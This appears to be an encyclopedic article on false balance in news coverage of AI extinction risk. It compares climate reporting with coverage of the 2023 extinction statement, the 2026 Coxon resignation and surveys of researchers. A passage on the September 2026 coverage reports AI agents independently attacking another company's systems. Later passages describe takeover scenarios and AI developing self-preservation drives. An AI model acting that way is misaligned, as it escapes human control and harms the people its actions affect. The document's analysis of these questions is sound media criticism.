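# False balance in news coverage of AI extinction risk

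## What false balance is and how climate reporting turned against it

Critics of news coverage disagree about whether a story should quote a sceptic when scientists or company insiders warn of extinction risk, the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. Some say that doing so repeats an old mistake of climate reporting. Others think the warnings already get too much credence, or that they draw attention away from the damage AI does today. The debate usually refers to the 2023 extinction statement, a one-sentence warning in which leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the statement public on 30 May of that year.

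### How two quotations become two camps

False balance, which critics also call both-siding or bothsidesism, means presenting two views as closer in support than the evidence or expert opinion makes them. Reporters can do this without meaning to mislead. In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005), Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traced the problem to reporters rarely having the time or training to tell which of two experts is right. Even a science specialist may have to cover both nanotechnology and stem cells. Reporters who cannot check a claim therefore fall back on the professional norms of objectivity and balance. To be objective, they at least reproduce the claim accurately, and to be balanced, they add the rival claims, on the theory that the truth is somewhere among them.

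Dunwoody wrote that when researchers gave people balanced stories, the readers concluded that no one knows what is true. News coverage also gives a claim more standing, even among specialists. She cited a comparison of papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that those the *New York Times* covered received almost 75 per cent more scientific citations than similar papers it had not covered. A dissenter with little support among colleagues therefore benefits both from being covered and from being presented as the other side's equal.

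In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether hearing from one expert on each side makes people think experts are evenly divided. He showed about 400 Americans the results of a real poll of economists. Some saw only the percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Others also saw two short comments, one from an economist on each side. On one question, 93 per cent of the economists had agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent had disagreed.

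On questions like that one, participants who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were less inclined to think there was enough of it to guide government policy, even though the exact figures were on the same screen. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists.

Koehler offered several explanations without settling on one. People may fail to discount a quotation that was chosen because it dissents. They may take one speaker on each side as a sign that opinion is evenly split. Or the conflict may leave them with a general sense of uncertainty. In a companion experiment with film reviews, two middling excerpts did not blur people's judgements the way two clashing ones did, which suggests that the conflict matters more than the extra text. These experiments differ from newspaper stories about science, and the earlier studies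 that Koehler reviewed had mixed results. In one of them, from 2004, adding a dissenting expert to a news article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers.

### The climate record

Climate change became the standard example of false balance largely because of one study of newspaper stories. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled every sixth news story on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. This gave them 636 of 3,543 stories, and 340 of the 636 addressed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

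| How reporters treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

The authors judged that the stories in the second row came closest to the science. A 1995 *Washington Post* article is typical of those in the first row. The reporter described the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, and then quoted a London weather forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to be remembered as the scientific blunder of the century.

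In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human role in climate change. The even split began in 1990, as the issue became political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Some opponents of climate policy understood that this kind of coverage was useful to them. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 plan, drafted by a group from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations, with a media budget of $600,000. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

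*Balance as bias* also counted stories about what to do, found that 78.20 per cent of them gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action, and called that bias too. A blogger's reply, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), faulted this handling of science and policy. The criticism is sound, because whether emission cuts should be compulsory depends on costs and values as well as on physics. The blogger also pointed to surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. If the surveys were right, the balanced stories had done less harm than the count implied, but a count of stories cannot settle that because it doesn't measure their effect on readers.

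*When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants read contrarian statements, such as the claim that climate change is not a problem, either alone or next to the arguments of trained climate scientists (Northwestern University, *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting*, 2021). In both cases, participants perceived less agreement among experts, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. Participants who then read a statement of where the evidence and most experts stood showed no such drop, and on some measures their belief in climate change and their sense of the consensus rose.

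That result is more encouraging than Koehler's, whose participants had exact figures and still misjudged expert agreement. The two are compatible, since stating the consensus can undo much of the harm without undoing all of it. Placement probably does not explain the gap, because perceived agreement in Koehler's test did not depend on whether the figures came before or after the quotations. Format might explain it, since Koehler suspected that a bare table is easy to overlook. He cited a study of vaccine coverage in which the numbers did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of scientists from the majority.

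### What the BBC changed

The best-documented change of policy was at the BBC, and it was slow. The geneticist Steve Jones assessed the broadcaster's science coverage for the *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), commissioned by the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC. He thought most of the coverage excellent. His main complaint was that the BBC applied its impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way, which gave marginal opinion too much room on vaccines, genetically modified crops and above all the climate. For example, when the current-affairs programme *Newsnight* covered an inquiry that had upheld the honesty of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, a prominent climate change denier spoke first and last and got the most airtime.

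Jones discussed such items alongside two polls. In a 2008 survey of Earth scientists, 97 per cent of the specialists in atmospheric physics said human activity had played a significant part in the warming. In a British poll of early 2010, fewer than half of the public thought scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. Jones acknowledged that the gap might be evidence of media failure, though the two polls alone cannot show what caused it.

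The Trust accepted the criticism and ruled that programme makers had to distinguish well-established fact from opinion and make the distinction clear to the audience, without shutting critics out. By late 2012, according to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012), the BBC had appointed a science editor, set up a forum across its divisions and begun to train its editors. *Newsnight*'s science editor had also suggested that a discussion of primate research should feature two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti". But the old format survived. That September, *Newsnight* followed a careful report on Arctic sea ice with a debate between a sceptical Conservative MP and the leader of the Green Party. The programme had apparently booked them to discuss policy, but they ended up arguing about the science.

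*'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that Jones told a public debate in March 2014 that BBC News was still making the same mistakes. Three years later Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims on Radio 4's *Today* programme, and the regulator Ofcom ruled in 2018 that the presenter had not challenged him enough. After the ruling, the BBC sent its journalists guidance on reporting climate change. Hickman (2018), in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*, understood this to be the BBC's first formal guidance on the subject.

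That four-page note, the BBC's *Climate Change* crib sheet, told staff that coverage of the basic science did not need a "denier" for balance, any more than a football report needed someone to dispute last Saturday's score. It still allowed sceptics to debate how fast and how severe the warming will be, and what governments should do, provided journalists made each guest's affiliations clear.

### Counting heads on air

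The BBC had arrived at an approach close to the weight-of-evidence reporting that Dunwoody proposed in 2005, in which reporters cover a dispute and tell the audience how much evidence and how many experts support each view. They still quote accurately and include dissent. They have to find out what most specialists think, which is ordinary reporting, but they do not have to decide who is right, which they usually cannot do.

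The method favours neither the alarming side of a story nor the reassuring one. In Dunwoody's own example, Richard Kerr of the journal *Science* wrote in October 2005 about the fear that melting ice could shut down the Atlantic circulation and chill Europe. He gave the views of scientists who still considered a shutdown a major concern, but also told readers that most experts expected a slowdown rather than a collapse.

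### When the charge is fair

An accusation of false balance against a newsroom is a factual claim about expert opinion, and it can be wrong. It has to concern a proposition definite enough for a specialist to accept or reject. "Human activity is warming the climate" is definite enough, but "Climate change is a crisis" combines a measurement, a forecast and a view about what matters, and a scientist may accept one of these and doubt another. The BBC's note keeps to definite propositions, while the Boykoffs' count of policy stories does not.

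Someone must also have found out what the experts think. *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (Witynski 2022) gives Rapp's favourite comparison, in which 99 doctors advise a patient to have life-saving surgery and one disagrees. Most people would listen to the 99. The patient knows how the doctors are divided, but a reporter with neither a survey of the right specialists nor a review that the field broadly accepts cannot tell a lone crank from someone whose view half the field quietly shares.

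The strength of expert agreement also depends on its basis. Agreement among experts who share a hunch or all rely on one study is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number who have checked a result separately. Jones wrote that opinion polls do not define truth, and he set out the measurements before he cited his poll of scientists. Carbon dioxide had risen from 280 to 390 parts per million since about 1800, and three independent sets of temperature records agreed with one another.

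Where any of this is missing, a journalist can make the opposite error and report agreement among experts who are divided. For example, when Koehler's economists were asked whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 per cent agreed, 36 per cent disagreed and the rest were uncertain. A story that quoted only those who agreed, to avoid false balance, would have misled readers, who would have been well served by two opposing quotations.

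Climate science may have passed through such a stage too. Jones wrote in 2011 that there had been a genuine scientific debate about the reality of climate change some two decades earlier, about when the Boykoffs' run of biased years begins. The Boykoffs could answer that a conference of more than 700 scientists declared a clear consensus in November 1990. But that consensus was about how much warming to expect in the twenty-first century, and the UN's climate panel described the human influence as "discernible" only some years later. A few of the earliest balanced stories were perhaps fair when they ran, but by 2002 such stories could no longer be defended on those grounds.

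Audiences have a different objection, which is that they want to hear every side. The Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'* draws on surveys of 9,388 American adults and 11,889 journalists in early 2022. It found that 76 per cent of the public thought journalists should always strive to give all sides equal coverage, while 55 per cent of journalists said that not every side always deserves it. Support for equal coverage was higher among people with little or no trust in news organisations (84 per cent) than among those with at least a fair amount (66 per cent). A newsroom that leaves out dissenters therefore risks confirming the suspicions of people who already distrust the news.

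Defenders of weight-of-evidence reporting can reasonably reply that Pew asked about the sides of issues in general, including tax and abortion as well as atmospheric physics, and that a reader may want both to hear a dissenter and to know that he is one in a hundred. Weight-of-evidence reporting can provide both, but it does not give the 76 per cent the equal coverage they asked for. If Koehler is right, including a dissenter will also leave some readers thinking the experts are more divided than they are, even when the exact numbers appear next to him.

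## How the press has covered extinction warnings since 2023

The extinction statement that reporters covered on 30 May 2023 was 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It included no probability, date or explanation of how AI would kill people.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Hendrycks said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers added in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that they hoped to open up discussion and that people found it difficult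 to voice concern about the most severe risks.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. They included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun, led AI research at Meta and did not sign. In its press release, the Center noted that Meta's leaders were missing and listed signatories who were professors of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, the kinds of dangers to which the statement compares AI.

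The text is so short that a researcher could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. This also makes it hard to contradict. A reporter looking for the other side had no single claim to put to a sceptic, who might dispute the size of the risk, how soon it could arrive, its rank among other problems, or the good faith of the executives.

### Five stories about one sentence

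Five news stories show how reporters covered the warning, though five are too few to represent all the coverage. They are Roose's, the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), NPR's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), and the Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), in the short version that the local broadcaster News 12 New York ran.

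| Story | Sceptics quoted or cited | Position | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | "Some skeptics", unnamed | Middle | Whether AI is mature enough to be a threat |
| BBC | LeCun, Arvind Narayanan, Elizabeth Renieris | From the fourth sentence on | Whether the danger is realistic, and whether it should come first |
| Los Angeles Times | Alex Kantrowitz, Brian Merchant | End | The motives behind the warning |
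| NPR | None | – | – |
| Associated Press | None | – | – |

The BBC gave the doubters the most room. It quoted a tweet in which LeCun said that AI researchers most commonly responded to such prophecies by "face palming". Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had previously told the BBC that disaster scenarios were unrealistic because current AI was "nowhere near capable enough". Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worried more about biased automated decisions and misinformation. It then included a reply from Hendrycks, who said that nobody should treat future risks and present concerns as rivals.

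Much of the disagreement in the BBC's coverage is about priorities and about current versus future systems, though it reads as a dispute over whether AI could kill everyone. Narayanan was talking about the AI systems of the time, while the signatories were worried about later ones, so both could have been right. Renieris compared priorities and, in the remarks the BBC quoted, did not say how likely extinction was.

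LeCun made a claim about expert opinion, and Hendrycks made the opposite one to Roose, saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". A survey of AI researchers could test both claims, but neither outlet cited one, nor did the other three. The BBC wrote that "many other experts" shared the sceptics' view, without saying how many there were or what they were experts in. A list of signatories doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show how many people would have refused to sign. The reported length of the list also varied, from "dozens" of supporters at the BBC to 350 in Roose's article.

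Roose does not name his sceptics, so a reader could not look up their record, and in the next paragraph he answers them with people who think AI is improving fast. The Los Angeles Times questioned the motives behind the warnings. Kantrowitz, a technology writer, called the centre's funding opaque and speculated about a link to the executives' calls for regulation, and Merchant, the paper's technology columnist, had argued that doomsaying served Altman's marketing. Those are reasonable things to print about a chief executive, but they explain much less about Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

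NPR's story overstates what the experts signed. It opens with experts saying that it is time to limit AI so that it does not take control or destroy the world, and it goes on to call their text a "we're-on-the-brink-of-crisis statement". The 22-word text does not call for limits or say that a crisis is close. Quoting a sceptic such as LeCun would not necessarily have fixed this, because he would have appeared to be opposing a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

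### A magazine that covers the end of the world

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which sets the Doomsday Clock, has long covered warnings of catastrophe. Its report on the statement cited Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who had tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

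In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* of 7 June 2023, the editor, John Mecklin, described the report as a short piece that simply recorded the statement and the differing views of it. He thought the warnings would be useful if they pushed governments to start managing AI. He also said that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and described AGI as the kind of machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity. The board that sets the clock had discussed those differences.

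So an editor with strong professional reasons to take extinction seriously saw no conflict between reporting the warning and reporting the doubt. In their introduction, the interviewers go further and suggest that because experts are debating an existential threat, AI at least seems to be an existential question, and journalists may have to get used to covering it as one. This is a low bar, because the existence of a debate also kept climate sceptics on the air, and it doesn't show how the two sides compare in size or evidence.

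### Whose voices lead

Systematic studies of AI coverage have mostly examined its tone and sources. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, summarised several of them in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The institute's study of British outlets in 2018 found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the distinct sources, almost twice universities' share. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in Canada's established media, and a review of 30 published studies found that most reported coverage with largely positive evaluations of AI and an economic slant.

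These results don't fit the common complaint that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen acknowledged that such stories exist, citing Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented what she calls an "AI panic" in the media. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* offers one explanation, that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. But Nielsen judged that, overall, coverage was led by industry and tended to take claims at face value.

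Most of that research predates the chatbot boom. Early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between great promise and "imminent and systemic dangers", which is closer to Weiss-Blatt's account. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the 2023 statement was itself an announcement with three chief executives among its top signatories, and a newsroom that follows industry sources will report their fears as readily as their products. The public-radio programme On the Media has discussed a related worry, that even critical coverage can feed the hype.

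The figures in Nielsen's survey of the field do not measure how often reporters paired an extinction warning with a sceptic. The Boykoffs made a similar count for climate stories. The share of industry sources is a poor substitute because it would include Altman whether he was warning of extinction or launching a product.

### Coxon and Hubinger

On the evening of 8 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, all but the last few months of that time at OpenAI. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill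 us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), then publicly agreed with him. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

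The endorsement made the story much bigger. Amrith Ramkumar, the reporter who had the exclusive, said in a PBS interview carried by TPT that others at the company might have distanced themselves from Coxon, but one of its top scientists had sided with Coxon. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On 14 September Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!", and her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, told viewers to be "extremely worried".

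The attribution of Hubinger's estimate changed as others repeated it. He had written "I personally think", but Ramkumar retold this as "we think", as though Anthropic's scientists had agreed on a number. On ABC the next week, David Muir credited the figure to "a former AI researcher", though Hubinger still had his job. The clips from NBC and ABC come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a hostile column that picked the most excitable moments, but the wording is the broadcasters' own.

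Axios was more careful but still blurred the outcomes. It listed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction next to Amodei's 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. It did tell readers that "doom" is a catch-all, and that inside a lab a 10 per cent figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It left out that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and feared what might come from AI improving itself, a qualification many readers would have wanted. Stanciuc explained that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate.

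No one in the Axios story argued that the risk was small. In the ABC passage that Fox quoted, President Trump provided the opposition to the insiders, calling the danger a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president. This was poor balance because, like *Newsnight*'s debate between two politicians over Arctic ice, it told viewers little about what scientists thought.

Sceptical experts and journalists did get published, mostly under their own bylines in the opinion pages. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in *Prospect*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. In *The Intercept*, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of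 AI* (2026) argued for attention to present harms. These pieces were easy to find, but someone who watched only morning television would have missed them. By 24 September, Merchant (2026) had concluded in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the sceptics were losing.

A year earlier, NPR had taken a different approach in a report on the argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. Kaste (2025) ended with a reading list that paired the case itself with a rebuttal from *The Atlantic*, research suggesting that AI might not yet be speeding up AI development, and experts' doubts that human-level AI would arrive soon. Those items address steps in the argument, unlike a quotation about marketing, but they can go out of date. By September 2026, Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to accelerate AI research, so a reporter reusing the 2025 list would have had to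 check it first.

### The complaints about September

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), technology journalist Karl Bode angrily accused the press of claiming that AI had become as aware as a person and was about to wipe everyone out. He said the press had "zero evidence" for this and relied on the word of a man who had been at Anthropic for four months.

Part of this criticism is wrong. Coxon did not mention awareness in the post, and Bode's count leaves out the years at OpenAI. Coxon also made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. There was good evidence for this, since Hubinger said under his own name that he believed it. The second was that these people are right, and here Bode has a point. On NBC, Tyrangiel cited a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents independently attacked the systems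 of another company, Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that such agents can slip out of control and do damage, but it does little to show that AI could cause extinction. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that considered the whole affair an "op", made the same objection, complaining that Coxon never explained how AI gets from hacking one website to destroying humanity.

Bode also reported that Coxon went on Fox News and agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. This makes it harder to present Coxon as the equivalent of a climate scientist, but it has no bearing on Hubinger's estimate.

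In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist and science communicator, worried more narrowly about what would happen once people repeated Coxon's conditional wording, "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as a date. He pointed out that a forecast that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from a forecast that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that everyone will die, and each step needs its own argument.

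The principle is sound, but the coverage quoted above mostly kept the conditional. The *Journal* wrote that systems "could spiral out of control", and Muir spoke of a chance that AI "could" kill all humans. The critics dropped the word. The Daily Wire reported Coxon as warning that AI "is going to destroy all of humanity", and Bode described software as "poised" to do it. Broadcasters left out other information, such as whose estimate they were reporting and whether it referred to today's models. Davila Montenegro's proposal would have helped with that. He wants editors to say in the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert forecast or a hypothetical scenario, and to explain when a probability is someone's personal judgement.

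The last complaint is about how Coxon became so visible. The Daily Wire pointed out that the *Journal* did not mention how new he was at Anthropic until its tenth paragraph, and that officers of three AI policy groups had reposted him within 15 minutes. It said those groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires went further in a post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. One source also said the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

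The sources are anonymous, and the allegation is less clear-cut than it sounds. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with a third party. That could be true even if a firm started taking calls for him afterwards. The claim about Soares is more damaging, because a firm that booked Soares in advance must have known the resignation was coming.

If the report is right, viewers should have been told about the firm, just as the BBC's climate guidance asks journalists to make each guest's affiliations clear. Organised publicity is a reason to look harder at how a story reached the front page. The oil companies' 1998 plan was also organised publicity, but it was misleading because it conflicted with climate science, which reporters could have looked up. On AI, Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*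 that media coverage of the debate left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

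## Is the risk underreported, and does the climate comparison hold?

In *The media reckons with AGI* (Nieman Lab, December 2024), Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter *Transformer*, accused the press of repeating the mistake it made in covering climate change. The essay begins in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that people were warming the planet and that the results could be catastrophic. Hashim wrote that journalists then spent decades presenting the question as a two-sided debate, and that the public and politicians took the danger less seriously as a result. He feared that newsrooms were doing the same with AGI by treating it as a stunt by technology executives.

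The essay is mainly about AGI rather than extinction. Hashim argued that people inside AI companies sincerely expect to build AGI soon and that independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio agree, so reporters should ask what it would do to work, war, science and democracy. He mentioned catastrophic risks only after these. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, he called journalists' scepticism "very justified" because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed, but he still wanted reporters to treat AGI as a hypothetical and work through its consequences.

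Hashim also thought too few reporters covered AI. He was grants director at Tarbell, a non-profit, and a colleague there cited his estimate in *The Case for Journalism on AI*. He put the number of journalists covering AI worldwide at about 20 full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding Tarbell's own fellows. The post gives no method for the estimate, and Tarbell has an interest in a low number because it exists to support AI reporting. When a reader objected that sceptical coverage was legitimate, the colleague agreed and conceded that the charge of marketing hype was "not baseless".

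By the spring of 2025 several well-known journalists were making similar appeals. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* reported that people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him AGI was close. His colleague Kevin Roose wrote that most people underestimated what was happening, and Casey Newton and *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman argued along the same lines. The critic Max Read answered them in an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). He didn't think journalists had been underestimating AI, and pointed out that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were not sceptics. His main objection was to the term AGI, which has no accepted definition by which to measure its arrival. He said reporters who repeat the term help companies raise money.

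Hashim was right that the warnings are not marketing. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which reflects badly on the company. But sincere people can be wrong, and Read's point about money holds whether or not the executives believe what they say.

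Hashim's history needs some correction. In 1988 the press had not yet begun giving both sides equal space in climate stories, and by Jones's account scientists were still genuinely debating the subject at about that time. So if AGI in 2024 was like climate change in 1988, it was a subject on which a prominent scientist was ahead of many of his colleagues. Hansen turned out to be right, which is a good reason to give such warnings space, but it would not have justified leaving out the scientists who doubted him in 1988. Whatever the shortage of coverage in 2024, the risk is hard to call underreported after September 2026, when it opened the morning television news.

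### The same accusation in reverse

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the false balance favours the people who forecast extinction. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, her Techdirt review of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, she objects that the film places Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for years that advanced AI would kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt considers such predictions baseless, so in her view the film presents misinformation as expertise by placing him beside Li.

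The pairing is a poor summary of the film. By her own account, the cast also includes Bender and Timnit Gebru, who criticise AI on ethical grounds, the enthusiast Peter Diamandis, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the 2023 extinction statement. In her review, she doesn't mention Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, or Bengio, whom *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as the most cited living scientist. She also cites no survey of expert opinion, which she would need to show that the film misrepresents what experts think.

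Paul Christiano's career makes the argument from credentials harder still. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he invented a widely used way of training models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

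A takeover is not the same as extinction. Christiano used the term for a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and nobody, including an American president, can stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes further than that opening passage. Christiano also told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year. A careless editor could easily print this estimate of AI's capability as the chance that it will overthrow the government.

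Weiss-Blatt has a better case when she asks for background checks. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the camps, but his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for policy work and messaging on existential risk. Viewers should know such things about a guest, as well as the chief executives' shareholdings.

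### What AI researchers told the pollsters

The most quoted evidence is a survey run in October 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered them $50, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. About 1,300 of the respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Across four versions of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome about that bad.

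Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines turned this into a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which people might survive. The answers were also inconsistent across different wordings of the question. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the disaster came from people's inability to control AI, although this is only one way AI could cause the disaster and so cannot be more likely than AI causing it in any way.

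The same article quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who refused to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, but only one of the four about extinction-level outcomes did, and the other three had medians as high or higher. The article also quoted Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, who regretted taking part because nobody had specified how AI was supposed to kill everyone.

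Others suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. Katja Grace responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation had described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. So the number did not come from committed campaigners, but many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject. Their agreement is closer to a shared hunch than to a result that several laboratories have checked.

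The survey is also old. Its respondents thought it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but AI was doing that by 2026. Their 5 per cent is best read as the field's view in late 2023.

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain why experts' estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, most of them academics. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a debate between two guests leaves out people who hold both.

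Field found two clusters of respondents: those who see AI as a tool that people can control and turn off, and those who see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments about safety. Field concludes that better explanation would help, and it might, but doubt may also cause the unfamiliarity, since people tend not to read about ideas they find implausible. The safety researchers, who were by far the most worried, made up about 9 per cent of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship programme.

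O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and about 3 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent of answers, and somebody who names misinformation as their chief worry may still think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

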